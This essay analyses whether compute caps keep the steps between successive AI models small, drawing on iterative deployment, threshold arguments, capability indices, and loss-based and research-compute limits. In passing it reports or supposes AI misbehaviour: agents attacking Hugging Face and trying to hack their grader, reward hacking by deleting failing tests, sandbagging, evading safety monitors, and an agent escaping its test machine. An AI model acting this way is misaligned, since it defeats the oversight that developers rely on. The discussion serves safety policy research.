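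If METR is right, the steady rise of the index is a misleading guide to the next step. Two sources of progress happened to offset each other in 2026, and nothing ensures that they will continue to. A developer that had a much better base model and also found a way to make better use of long reasoning would get both gains in one model. A compute cap limits neither gain directly, and the part that comes from letting the model write more when it is used would not count toward its training compute.

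## What iterative deployment needs from each step

A compute cap can't guarantee small capability steps, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can add a lot of ability with little training compute. How much this matters depends on why people want small steps. The usual reason is iterative deployment, which requires developers to learn from each model how to make the next one safer.

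### The case for learning from each model

In its strategy statement of February 2023, OpenAI argued that planning for AGI without real-world feedback is very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It wanted to release a model, see what went wrong and adjust quickly. The public would encounter each new ability while the stakes were still fairly low, and governments would have time to write rules. Releasing weaker models first would also leave fewer situations in which people had only one chance to get things right.

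OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases iterative deployment on a view of how AI progresses. If AGI came in one sudden leap, developers could only practise for it, and they should treat today's models with more caution than the models' abilities seem to warrant. If AGI is instead one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI writes that it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it expected a sudden leap at the time.

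Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes this history. He argues that OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, holding a model back for a while is compatible with iterative deployment.

The case for iterative deployment assumes that lessons from one model hold for the next and that mistakes stay correctable. Suppose users discover that a model will help write a computer virus if they describe the job as a school exercise. The developer adds such requests to its safety training, and the next model refuses them. This works only if the next model responds to the training as the last one did, and if nobody did irreparable damage before the fix.

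The next model must therefore resemble the last in the ways that matter for safety. It should have roughly the same dangerous skills and respond similarly to safety training, and people should still be able to check its work. Similar benchmark scores don't ensure any of this. OpenAI partly concedes the point, writing that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

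In September 2026, Amodei said that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. In his view, studying them to prevent today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but current models are an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, lessons from one model can apply to the next and still be of little use several generations later. Extra time is then most useful when the models available to study are already close to the dangerous ones.

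### Which safeguards work when

The size of a step and whether anyone foresaw it affect which safeguards a developer can rely on.

Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, was a small and foreseeable step. Anthropic placed it about one point above the trend of its earlier models on AECI, the company's capability index, and that difference was within the margin of error. Most existing safeguards should work for such a model, including filters trained on earlier attacks and human review of suspicious requests. Any failures will probably be familiar ones that happen slightly more or less often.

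A small step can also bring an unforeseen skill. Suppose a model's average score on biology tests rises by two points, as its developer predicted, but the model can now work out from a photograph why a laboratory culture has failed. Nobody tested for this skill, so no filter covers it. The developer has to rely on safeguards that don't require knowing the skill in advance, such as releasing the model to a limited group first, keeping records of how people use it, and being able to withdraw it. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its parameters for anyone to download.

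One such skill can matter more than a large rise in the average score, because a harmful project often fails at its weakest stage. Suppose an attack requires five skills, and a benchmark covers 100 skills, including those five. The old model succeeds 90% of the time at 99 of the skills and 1% of the time at the remaining one, which the attack needs. The table compares two possible successors.

| Model | Average over 100 skills | Chance that the attack works |
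|---|---|---|
| Old model | 89.1% | 0.7% |
| Successor that improves to 99% on the other 99 skills | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Successor that improves only on the weak skill, to 50% | 89.6% | 33% |

The second successor is about fifty times as likely as the old model to complete the attack, even though the first looks far more impressive. The chances of success at each stage multiply, and the same effect makes exact-match scores jump. The missing skill also depends on the attacker, since a trained biologist may need help with a stage that a novice with a good model could manage.

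If a developer foresees a large step in capability, it can use safeguards that take months to prepare. For example, if its experiments indicate that the next model will be able to break into well-defended software, it can warn software makers, improve its own security before there is a model to steal, and plan to give defenders access first. It can also decide not to train the model. However, a developer can accurately forecast what a model will be able to do without knowing how it will behave. It might predict the new model's programming score to within a point and still not know whether safety training that worked on the old model will work on this one. It would need to test the model's behaviour at several stages of training.

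The worst case is a large step that nobody foresees. Suppose a developer applies a new reinforcement learning method to an existing base model, expects a modest gain, and gets an agent that can break out of the computer it is being tested on. Testing before release comes too late, because the test itself is dangerous. Safeguards help only if the developer set them up before it had any reason to think they were necessary. These include computers with no internet connection, few permissions for the agent, and a rule that training stops if scores go well above the forecast.

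A compute cap mainly helps by making large steps from added compute less likely. It does little about an unforeseen skill that appears in a small step. It also wouldn't have prevented the last example, because the new method might use hardly any additional compute.

### The threshold objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that gradual steps would not be enough even if every ability improved smoothly. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. People can study a safety method's failure if it happens before that point, but a later failure may leave nobody able to correct anything. Developers must therefore rely on methods they could safely test only on weaker models, and a model that could not escape human control gives limited evidence about the behavior of one that could. Yudkowsky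 and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

Smaller steps don't remove the difficulty, because however many models developers train, one of them will be the first that could succeed.

Yudkowsky has long used nuclear reactors to illustrate how a smooth change can cross such a threshold. A reactor's behavior depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. A chain reaction dies out if that number is 0.99, but at 1.01 it grows by 1% in each generation and is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 generations. Someone who knew only that the number was rising smoothly would not know that anything special happens at 1. The physicists who built the first reactor knew where the threshold was because they had a theory that predicted it, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

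When OpenAI published its loss chart in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is too strong for ordinary benchmarks, where forecasters can often predict a model's average score to within a few points, but it is much fairer for the abilities that people most wanted to know about. In OpenAI's chart, groundbreaking mathematics starts at a loss of about 0.76, and there is no sign that anyone had predicted a figure close to that.

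A threshold can be hard to locate even when a company has chosen it and has all the data. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The thresholds that concern Yudkowsky and Soares are even harder to locate, because nobody has defined them as a number.

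### The gradualist reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument on the other side in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at the same things. That system will already be very valuable, so people will use it widely and see its effects. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, so even this "slow takeoff" would be extremely fast and would give only limited warning.

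Christiano expects few large jumps in fields where many people compete to improve a product, because they find the easy improvements early and adopt them one at a time. The research group AI Impacts studied how often past technologies had jumped. By 2020 it had examined nearly 40 measures of progress, such as the size of ships and the time taken to cross the Atlantic. It found ten events that each brought a sudden jump of more than a century's progress at the previous rate, and 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. The ten events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

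About a third of the measures had at least one jump equal to more than a century of progress. AI Impacts had chosen many of these measures because it suspected a jump, so the proportion among all technologies is probably lower. Large jumps are thus uncommon, but a developer can't dismiss them as flukes, and it is worrying that the short list of examples includes nuclear weapons.

The historical counts don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they can accept all of Christiano's smooth curves and still say that a threshold lies somewhere along each one. In a separate reply, Christiano agrees that people may get only one try at controlling the first AI that could defeat them, but argues that they can still learn something useful from earlier failures. Weaker models may fail in similar ways while the damage they can do is still limited.

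An incident of roughly this kind happened in the summer of 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal but thinks a more capable group with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet. Gradualists can point out that a serious failure appeared while it was still survivable, and that it persuaded the head of a leading company to call for a slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that experience with earlier models hadn't led OpenAI to prevent it, and that people may fix the failures they see without fixing the cause.

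OpenAI has become somewhat more cautious. In *Built for broad benefit*, it supports an international organisation that could help the world coordinate action, including slowing frontier development when safety needs time to catch up. OpenAI also expects AI systems to do a significant part of its research by March 2028, and argues that people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. Iterative deployment would then depend on both studying each model and using it to help make the next one safe.

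### A one-off jump or a faster trend

The models of 2025 and 2026 partly test both views. *Over eight months of progress in two* tracks Anthropic's scores on AECI, which had been rising almost linearly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored about 161. At the earlier rate, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

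One surprising model isn't enough to distinguish a one-off jump from the start of a faster trend. After a one-off jump, later models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If the trend has become faster, their lead over the old trend keeps growing. When Anthropic fitted a new trend starting at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. When it started the new trend at Opus 4.6 instead, the rate rose to 4.28 times the earlier rate.

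Opus 4.7, the next public model, was about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This supports the idea that the jump was a one-off, but Opus 4.7 is an imperfect comparison because Mythos Preview belonged to a different, more capable model family.

METR had better evidence because Anthropic gave it the scores of unreleased models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores rule out a single step at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. Someone who looked only at public models, he writes, could still have argued for that explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.)

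The size of the acceleration is much less certain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa adds that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

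The choice between these estimates affects how large a step people should prepare for. The table assumes an old rate of 15.5 points a year and a new model four months after the last.

| Reading of the AECI scores | New rate compared with old | Expected gain in four months |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old rate | 1 | 5 points |
| Faster trend from Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 10 points |
| Faster trend from Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 22 points |
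| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 10 points (8 to 14) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 6 to 15 points |

The 22-point figure relies on very few models and is hard to believe. Even without it, reasonable estimates of the next step differ by a factor of three, so a safety team that prepared for 5 points might face 15 without any sudden change in the trend.

METR gets a lower estimate, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which could make its later progress look like more of an acceleration than it was. This partly supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later than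 OpenAI.

dprkay, whose preferred fit combines a jump at Mythos with a faster rate afterwards, also noticed that the Opus models had begun to gain on the Mythos line, at about 35 points a year. Anthropic may have been using Mythos to train its cheaper models. If so, one unusually strong model can enlarge the steps of the models below it for some time afterwards, and each of those steps might need little compute of its own.

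It is unclear how a compute cap would have affected this record. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. But as dprkay points out, the finding about compute may concern only the general trend. Mythos Preview itself could have been a large step up in compute, even if the overall trend was steady growth. Anthropic hasn't published its compute, so outsiders can't tell whether a cap of k = 2 or k = 4 would have blocked the model.

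The assessment also exposed a gap in iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it. Anthropic's staff can use a model before the public does, and some models never reach the public. Brinsa notes that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record stops at the previous generation. Lessons from outside users would then come too late for the next model, although the company can still learn from how its own staff use the unreleased one.

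### Disagreement between measures

An index that combines many benchmarks can't show how a step affects particular kinds of work. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is more concrete but very imprecise for the newest models. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on software tasks was about 5 hours, for Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

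The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the step from Opus 4.5 might have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

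Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety rule that allowed the time horizon to double with each model would permit much larger gains in ability at some points on the scale than at others.

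Benchmarks may also overstate how much a new model changes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Some gap is unsurprising, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task and often has no clear test of success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a similar contrast in METR's tests. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

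This unevenness is reassuring about some dangers, such as an AI that runs a research programme by itself, but less so about computer attacks, where success is easy to check and a model can try many times. It also means testers need many kinds of difficult tasks, which are increasingly expensive to produce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two human experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Without such tasks, a new model can get nearly everything right, and testers can't tell how much better it is than the last one.

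### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of Anthropic's trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress as discontinuities, so Mythos Preview would not qualify. But four months is a long time for people who have to repair software before attackers can exploit its flaws, and the change was much sharper in computer security than on the index.

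Some of the signs were visible in the previous model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could solve almost every challenge in Cybench, a set of security exercises, given 30 attempts at each. It also reproduced about two thirds of the known software flaws in a larger test called CyberGym. Anthropic noted signs of skills it had expected to see only later. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of 90% on Cybench for about December 2026. Their forecast was for a different set-up, but the exercises were clearly becoming too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one.

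Attackers must first find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 remained weak at the second step. In March, Anthropic still described the model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox, it had produced a working exploit only twice.

Anthropic repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview before announcing the model and got 181 working exploits. With human direction, the model also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. One of these flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic wrote that it had not trained the model specifically for this and attributed the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work. The CyberGym score rose from about 67% to 83%. Someone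 who saw only that score would have expected a substantial improvement, but not a roughly ninetyfold increase in working exploits.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. It first gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. This safeguard works for a large capability jump once the developer knows about it. Pre-release testing revealed this jump in time, although forecasting before training had given at best a vague warning. If Anthropic had published the model's parameters on the day it finished training, the discovery would have come too late.

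Gradualists can fairly say that the skill did not appear all at once. Two exploits in several hundred attempts is a success rate of less than 1%, but dense sampling is designed to detect such rates. Still, a developer can't tell from one low rate how quickly the rate will rise. That would have required the same measurement for several earlier models, which may all have failed every time.

Tests that gave credit for partial progress made the change look more gradual. The UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22, but Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The average of 16 steps showed that models could get halfway through the attack before any had completed it, but testers could not tell from it whether the next model would finish.

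## Changes that could make a compute cap more reliable

Most proposals for improving a compute cap either make each step between successive models smaller and easier to inspect, or limit something that training compute doesn't measure. These proposals address different gaps, so a developer would probably need several at once.

### Smaller steps and safety buffers

The simplest change is to lower k. To multiply compute by R under a cap of k, a developer must train

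n = ln(R) / ln(k)

successive models, rounded up. A cap of k = 2 turns one tenfold step into four: three doublings, which bring compute to eight times its starting level, and a last step of 1.25. That gives people three extra models to examine on the way.

The table shows the effect of this on a task where performance improves regularly with compute, using the curve interpolated earlier from GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. The last column adds the effect of six months of better methods, assuming a threefold improvement per year.

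| Cap | Models needed for a tenfold increase | Most points one compute step can add | Effective compute step |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 1 | 66 | 17 |
| k = 2 | 4 | 23 | 3.5 |
| k = 1.5 | 6 | 14 | 2.6 |
| k = 1.25 | 11 | 8 | 2.2 |
| k = 1 | – | 0 | 1.7 |

Lowering the cap from k = 10 to k = 2 helps a great deal. Lowering it further helps less, because better methods contribute a factor of 1.7 whatever the cap is. Eleven models at six-month intervals would take five and a half years, and shorter intervals would leave less time to test each model. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 for much the same reason.

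A safety buffer addresses a different failure, in which one model passes its tests and the next is already dangerous. The next step must be too small to jump over the buffer, the factor b in effective compute between the first warning and the danger. If methods improve by a factor of g a year and t is the number of years between models, the condition is

k × g^t < b

With the sixfold buffer that Anthropic adopted in 2023 and methods improving threefold a year, a cap of k = 2 meets this condition only if the models are less than 12 months apart. A cap of k = 4 meets it only if they are less than about four and a half months apart. If methods improve sixteenfold a year, the low end of MIRI's estimate for developers catching up, the limits fall to about five months for k = 2 and less than two months for k = 4. A developer that waits longer between models should therefore take a smaller compute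 step. After 18 months at threefold a year, better methods alone account for a factor of 5.2, so the sixfold buffer leaves room for a compute step of only about 1.15.

Applying the formula is harder than stating it. OpenAI's o1, whose gain was roughly equivalent to a 17-fold increase in compute, suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) can carry a model past a sixfold buffer with little extra compute. Evaluators also have trouble measuring b, which is largely why Anthropic gave up its buffer. In the Firefox tests, Opus 4.6's two working exploits were a warning sign, but they did not indicate that Mythos Preview would produce 181. Developers would be safer treating the first rare success as the trigger and preparing as if the next model will succeed routinely, although they would then sometimes prepare for dangers still several models away.

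### Tests during the training run

Because a training run passes through every smaller amount of compute before reaching its full amount, a developer can test intermediate stages without training extra models. The developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters at that moment), tests it, and continues training only if the results are acceptable. The 2023 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI already called for tests at fixed multiples of effective compute.

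*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023), a short LessWrong post, argued that tests should become more frequent as a training run approaches the performance of the best existing model. Hillebrandt proposed shortening the intervals between tests exponentially after 10²² FLOP. Training would stop automatically if scores began rising much faster, or if early tests suggested that the model would far surpass the best existing one.

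Suppose the previous model used one unit of compute and the new run may use two. The developer could test at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 1 unit, and then every 0.0625 units until the end, for a total of 21 tests. From the fourth test on, compute grows by at most 7% between tests, so on the GPT-3 addition curve the score could rise by only about 2 points from one test to the next.

This schedule can start testing too late if methods have improved. A run with methods three times as efficient would match the old model after about a third of a unit, before the first test. It would be better to schedule the tests by loss, which the developer can measure throughout the run with almost no extra compute, and to begin the resource-intensive tests when loss nears the old model's final value.

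Hillebrandt proposed a separate safeguard for new methods, whose effects vary more than those of added compute. A developer would first try a new method with far less compute than the frontier model used, perhaps 10¹⁹ FLOP, and stop if the small model was already much better than the frontier one. This test is too lax. If the frontier model used 10²⁵ FLOP, the small model could beat it only with a millionfold gain in efficiency, so the test would miss a tenfold gain, which would already be alarming. Comparing the small model with an older one trained with the same compute would catch the tenfold gain, provided that the developer repeats the comparison at several sizes, since some methods help much more in large runs.

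The post also proposed never training past 10²⁶ FLOP, because models might by then outscore the best humans on BIG-bench. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that limit, so it would have stopped very few of them, although it looked cautious in 2023.

Mid-training tests have practical problems too. Developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, and loss drops noticeably during this phase. A raw checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore looks weaker than a finished model with the same compute, and it hasn't had any post-training. To test it fairly, the developer must split off a copy, finish its training quickly and give it at least some RL. Doing this 21 times would be expensive, so most of the tests would have to be rougher.

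Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Testing 50 abilities 21 times gives 1,050 results, and if random variation makes 5% of them look like jumps, the developer will see about 52 spurious jumps. Hillebrandt suggests automated statistical methods that correct for the number of comparisons. These methods require stronger evidence for each jump, so they miss smaller real ones. Hillebrandt adds that a kink in the scores might be a sign of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

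Despite these problems, testing checkpoints during training is one of the more useful changes, because it can reveal abrupt learning within a single step, which a cap can't prevent. Developers should also test checkpoints during RL runs. In Sun and colleagues' programming experiments, an evaluator who tested only the base and final models would have seen a jump from failure to near-perfect success.

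### Caps on effective compute

Better methods are the largest gap in a compute cap, and the obvious way to close it is to limit the whole effective step. If K is the largest effective step allowed, the developer must keep

compute step × compute-equivalent gain ≤ K

With K = 4, a developer is allowed to double its compute if its methods have become twice as efficient, but it cannot increase compute at all if they have become four times as efficient.

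A cap on effective compute requires an estimate of how much new methods improve training efficiency. Comparing old and new methods in small runs beforehand can mislead when a method's benefit grows with scale. Estimating the gain from the finished model's loss is more reliable but comes too late to prevent the step. For example, suppose a developer doubles its compute under a limit of 4 because small runs suggested a twofold gain. If the full run reveals a threefold gain, the developer has taken an effective step of 6.

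The developer can avoid this by watching the loss during training and treating the cap on effective compute as a limit on loss. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with four times Chinchilla's effective compute would have a loss of about 1.89. A developer that doubled its compute and used methods it believed to be twice as efficient should expect to finish at that value. If the methods were actually four times as efficient, the loss would reach 1.89 roughly halfway through training, and the developer could stop there.

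The measurement also requires access to a company's old and new methods, which are the secrets its competitors most want to know. The developer could do the measurement alone, but it has an interest in a low figure. Evaluators working inside the company are better placed to do it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends giving such evaluators employee-like access, continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising the alarm. It prioritises the monitoring, permissions and security of AI agents inside companies, and the alignment of models, so measuring efficiency gains would be an additional task.

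METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the current limits of this arrangement. METR's staff could publish their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An embedded evaluator could probably certify that an effective step was closer to 3 than to 10, but it seems unlikely that one could distinguish 3.8 from 4.2. A cap on effective compute should therefore be set well below the step that people consider unsafe.

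### Limits on loss: OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI has proposed using loss directly. According to Kaplan's summary of the plan Pachocki put forward in November 2026, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki's limits are fixed levels of loss, and the time a developer spends at each one depends on progress in safety. A compute cap limits only the ratio between one model and the next, so developers can take the next step as soon as they like. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, overfeed.news reports, so one limit might be set just above 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate of improvement since February 2026, but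 would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate. The limit would apply at either rate, whether the improvement came from more compute, better methods or a backlog of both.

People outside OpenAI also noticed this advantage over compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally, who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency appears to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing schemes. Even Kaplan, who went on to criticise the plan, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

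OpenAI and Anthropic have no common scale for loss. They measure it on different private texts, so a loss of 0.70 at one can't be compared with a loss at the other. A third party could keep a secret test text and run every company's models on it, measuring loss per character so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't matter. Until someone arranges this, each company could set limits on its own scale. Mowshowitz thinks that would be acceptable at first, because the change from one model to the next within a family matters most.

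The lack of defined milestones is a bigger gap. Someone would have to decide what counts as being able to understand and monitor a model, and at what loss each milestone must be met. No theory connects loss to these abilities, so the first limits would be judgements about where danger begins, much like the thresholds in earlier safety policies.

### Anthropic's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026. He shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but raises three objections to relying on loss.

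Most importantly, loss doesn't measure what RL adds, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a safety limit needs an upper bound, and a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

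Developers could also make a model's loss look worse on purpose. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan thinks that changes such as adjusting the training could raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. As a crude invented example, suppose a developer mixes a little random guessing into every prediction, so that 90% of the probability follows the model and 10% is spread evenly over all possible tokens. The probability of the right token drops by about a tenth, and the loss rises by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's loss fell in nine months of 2026, yet anyone who knows how the guesses were mixed in can subtract them and recover the original model.

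An auditor with access to the model would catch that trick. A developer could also move the most useful training text from pretraining to a later stage and measure loss before that stage began, which would be harder to object to. A rule would have to specify exactly when to measure loss, and evaluators would have to understand the whole training process well enough to recognise when a company had rearranged it to get a better result. The compute count is harder to manipulate this way, because moving text to a later stage doesn't reduce the number of operations.

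Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone will lead companies to put more effort into RL, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of producing models that pursue the wrong goals. They might build smaller base models and train them much harder afterwards. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which give the model tasks and grade its attempts. If a grader is flawed, for example because it accepts a program that just deletes the failing tests, training strengthens the behaviour that exploits the flaw. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Anthropic says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

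This evidence supports the objection only partly. Anthropic describes the flawed environments as one contributing cause among others. The finding also concerns faulty environments rather than the amount of RL, so a company might address the problem by checking its environments more carefully. But checking thousands of them is difficult, and mistakes are easy to miss. If 1% of 5,000 environments had a serious flaw, 50 of them would train the model to do something its developer didn't intend. A company rushing to make up for a limit on pretraining would probably add environments faster than it could inspect them. Nobody has measured this risk, but it is plausible enough to count against a limit on loss alone.

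A compute cap creates a milder version of the same incentive, because a developer that has used little RL so far has plenty of room to add more.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the time at a limit finding better ways to train. Suppose a limit holds for a year while methods improve threefold and the available compute grows fourfold. Once the developer meets the safety milestone and the limit lifts, its next model could use 12 times as much effective compute. A cap of k = 2 on the next model's compute would reduce that to 6 times. Fixed limits on loss therefore work better alongside a cap on each step than in place of one, and the next limit should come soon after the last.

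### Kaplan's alternative measures

Four days before Kaplan's article, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan has now named three measures he would use alongside loss: a capability index such as ECI, measured after post-training; direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal adds that Kaplan wants auditors inside the companies to verify the figures, because outsiders can't examine unreleased models.

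Each measure covers something that loss leaves out. The index reflects gains from RL. The evasion tests check whether oversight still works, which is close to what Pachocki wants his milestones to establish. The estimate of research speed gives some warning that the next steps may come faster or be larger.

A simple way to combine several measures is to require a model to stay within a limit on each, so that a developer that evaded one limit would still face the others. With a minimum loss of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale and a maximum score of 145 on AECI, Anthropic's internal index, GPT-4o and o1 would pass, but the loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 and the index limit would stop o3.

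Kaplan's measures are closer to what people worry about, but they are less precise than loss and slower to obtain. A developer can watch loss during the run and stop, but it learns the index score only after post-training, when the model already exists, and a new set-up can raise the score later. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so people could dispute whether a developer had exceeded a legal limit of 2. Tests of evasion are reliable only if the model tries its best, which is least certain when the model is good at evasion.

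Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki wrote about limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. It would be sensible to use loss to decide when to stop a pretraining run, and the other measures to decide whether anyone may use the finished model.

### Limits on research compute

None of these rules limits the experiments, synthetic training text and AI agents that help a company find better methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would limit all three together.

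Each company would log every job on its chips, recording its GPU-hours and details such as the user, model and data. It would convert usage of different chips to a common unit and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to identify jobs that improved capabilities. These jobs include running experiments, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. An independent auditor would verify the totals before the company published them. In an example disclosure, capabilities research uses 64% of the company's compute and serving customers uses 19%. After reallocation, capabilities research falls to 19%, customers get 51%, and other research and misuse filters get 11% each.

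Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves) by a year. They consider a year too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They also say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because the matter is urgent.

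A cap set as a share of total compute is weaker when the total grows. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute then triples every year, its research compute returns to its original level after about 16 months. That is still well below what it would have been without the cap, but the share would have to keep falling to hold research compute steady.

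The proposal also doesn't limit how much training compute can increase from one model to the next. Suppose a company's chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and its last model took 2 × 10²⁵. Fifteen per cent of the year's compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if the company put all of that into one run, it could train a model with 7.5 times the compute of its last one. The research limit slows the improvement of methods, but a compute cap would still be needed to limit the increase between models.

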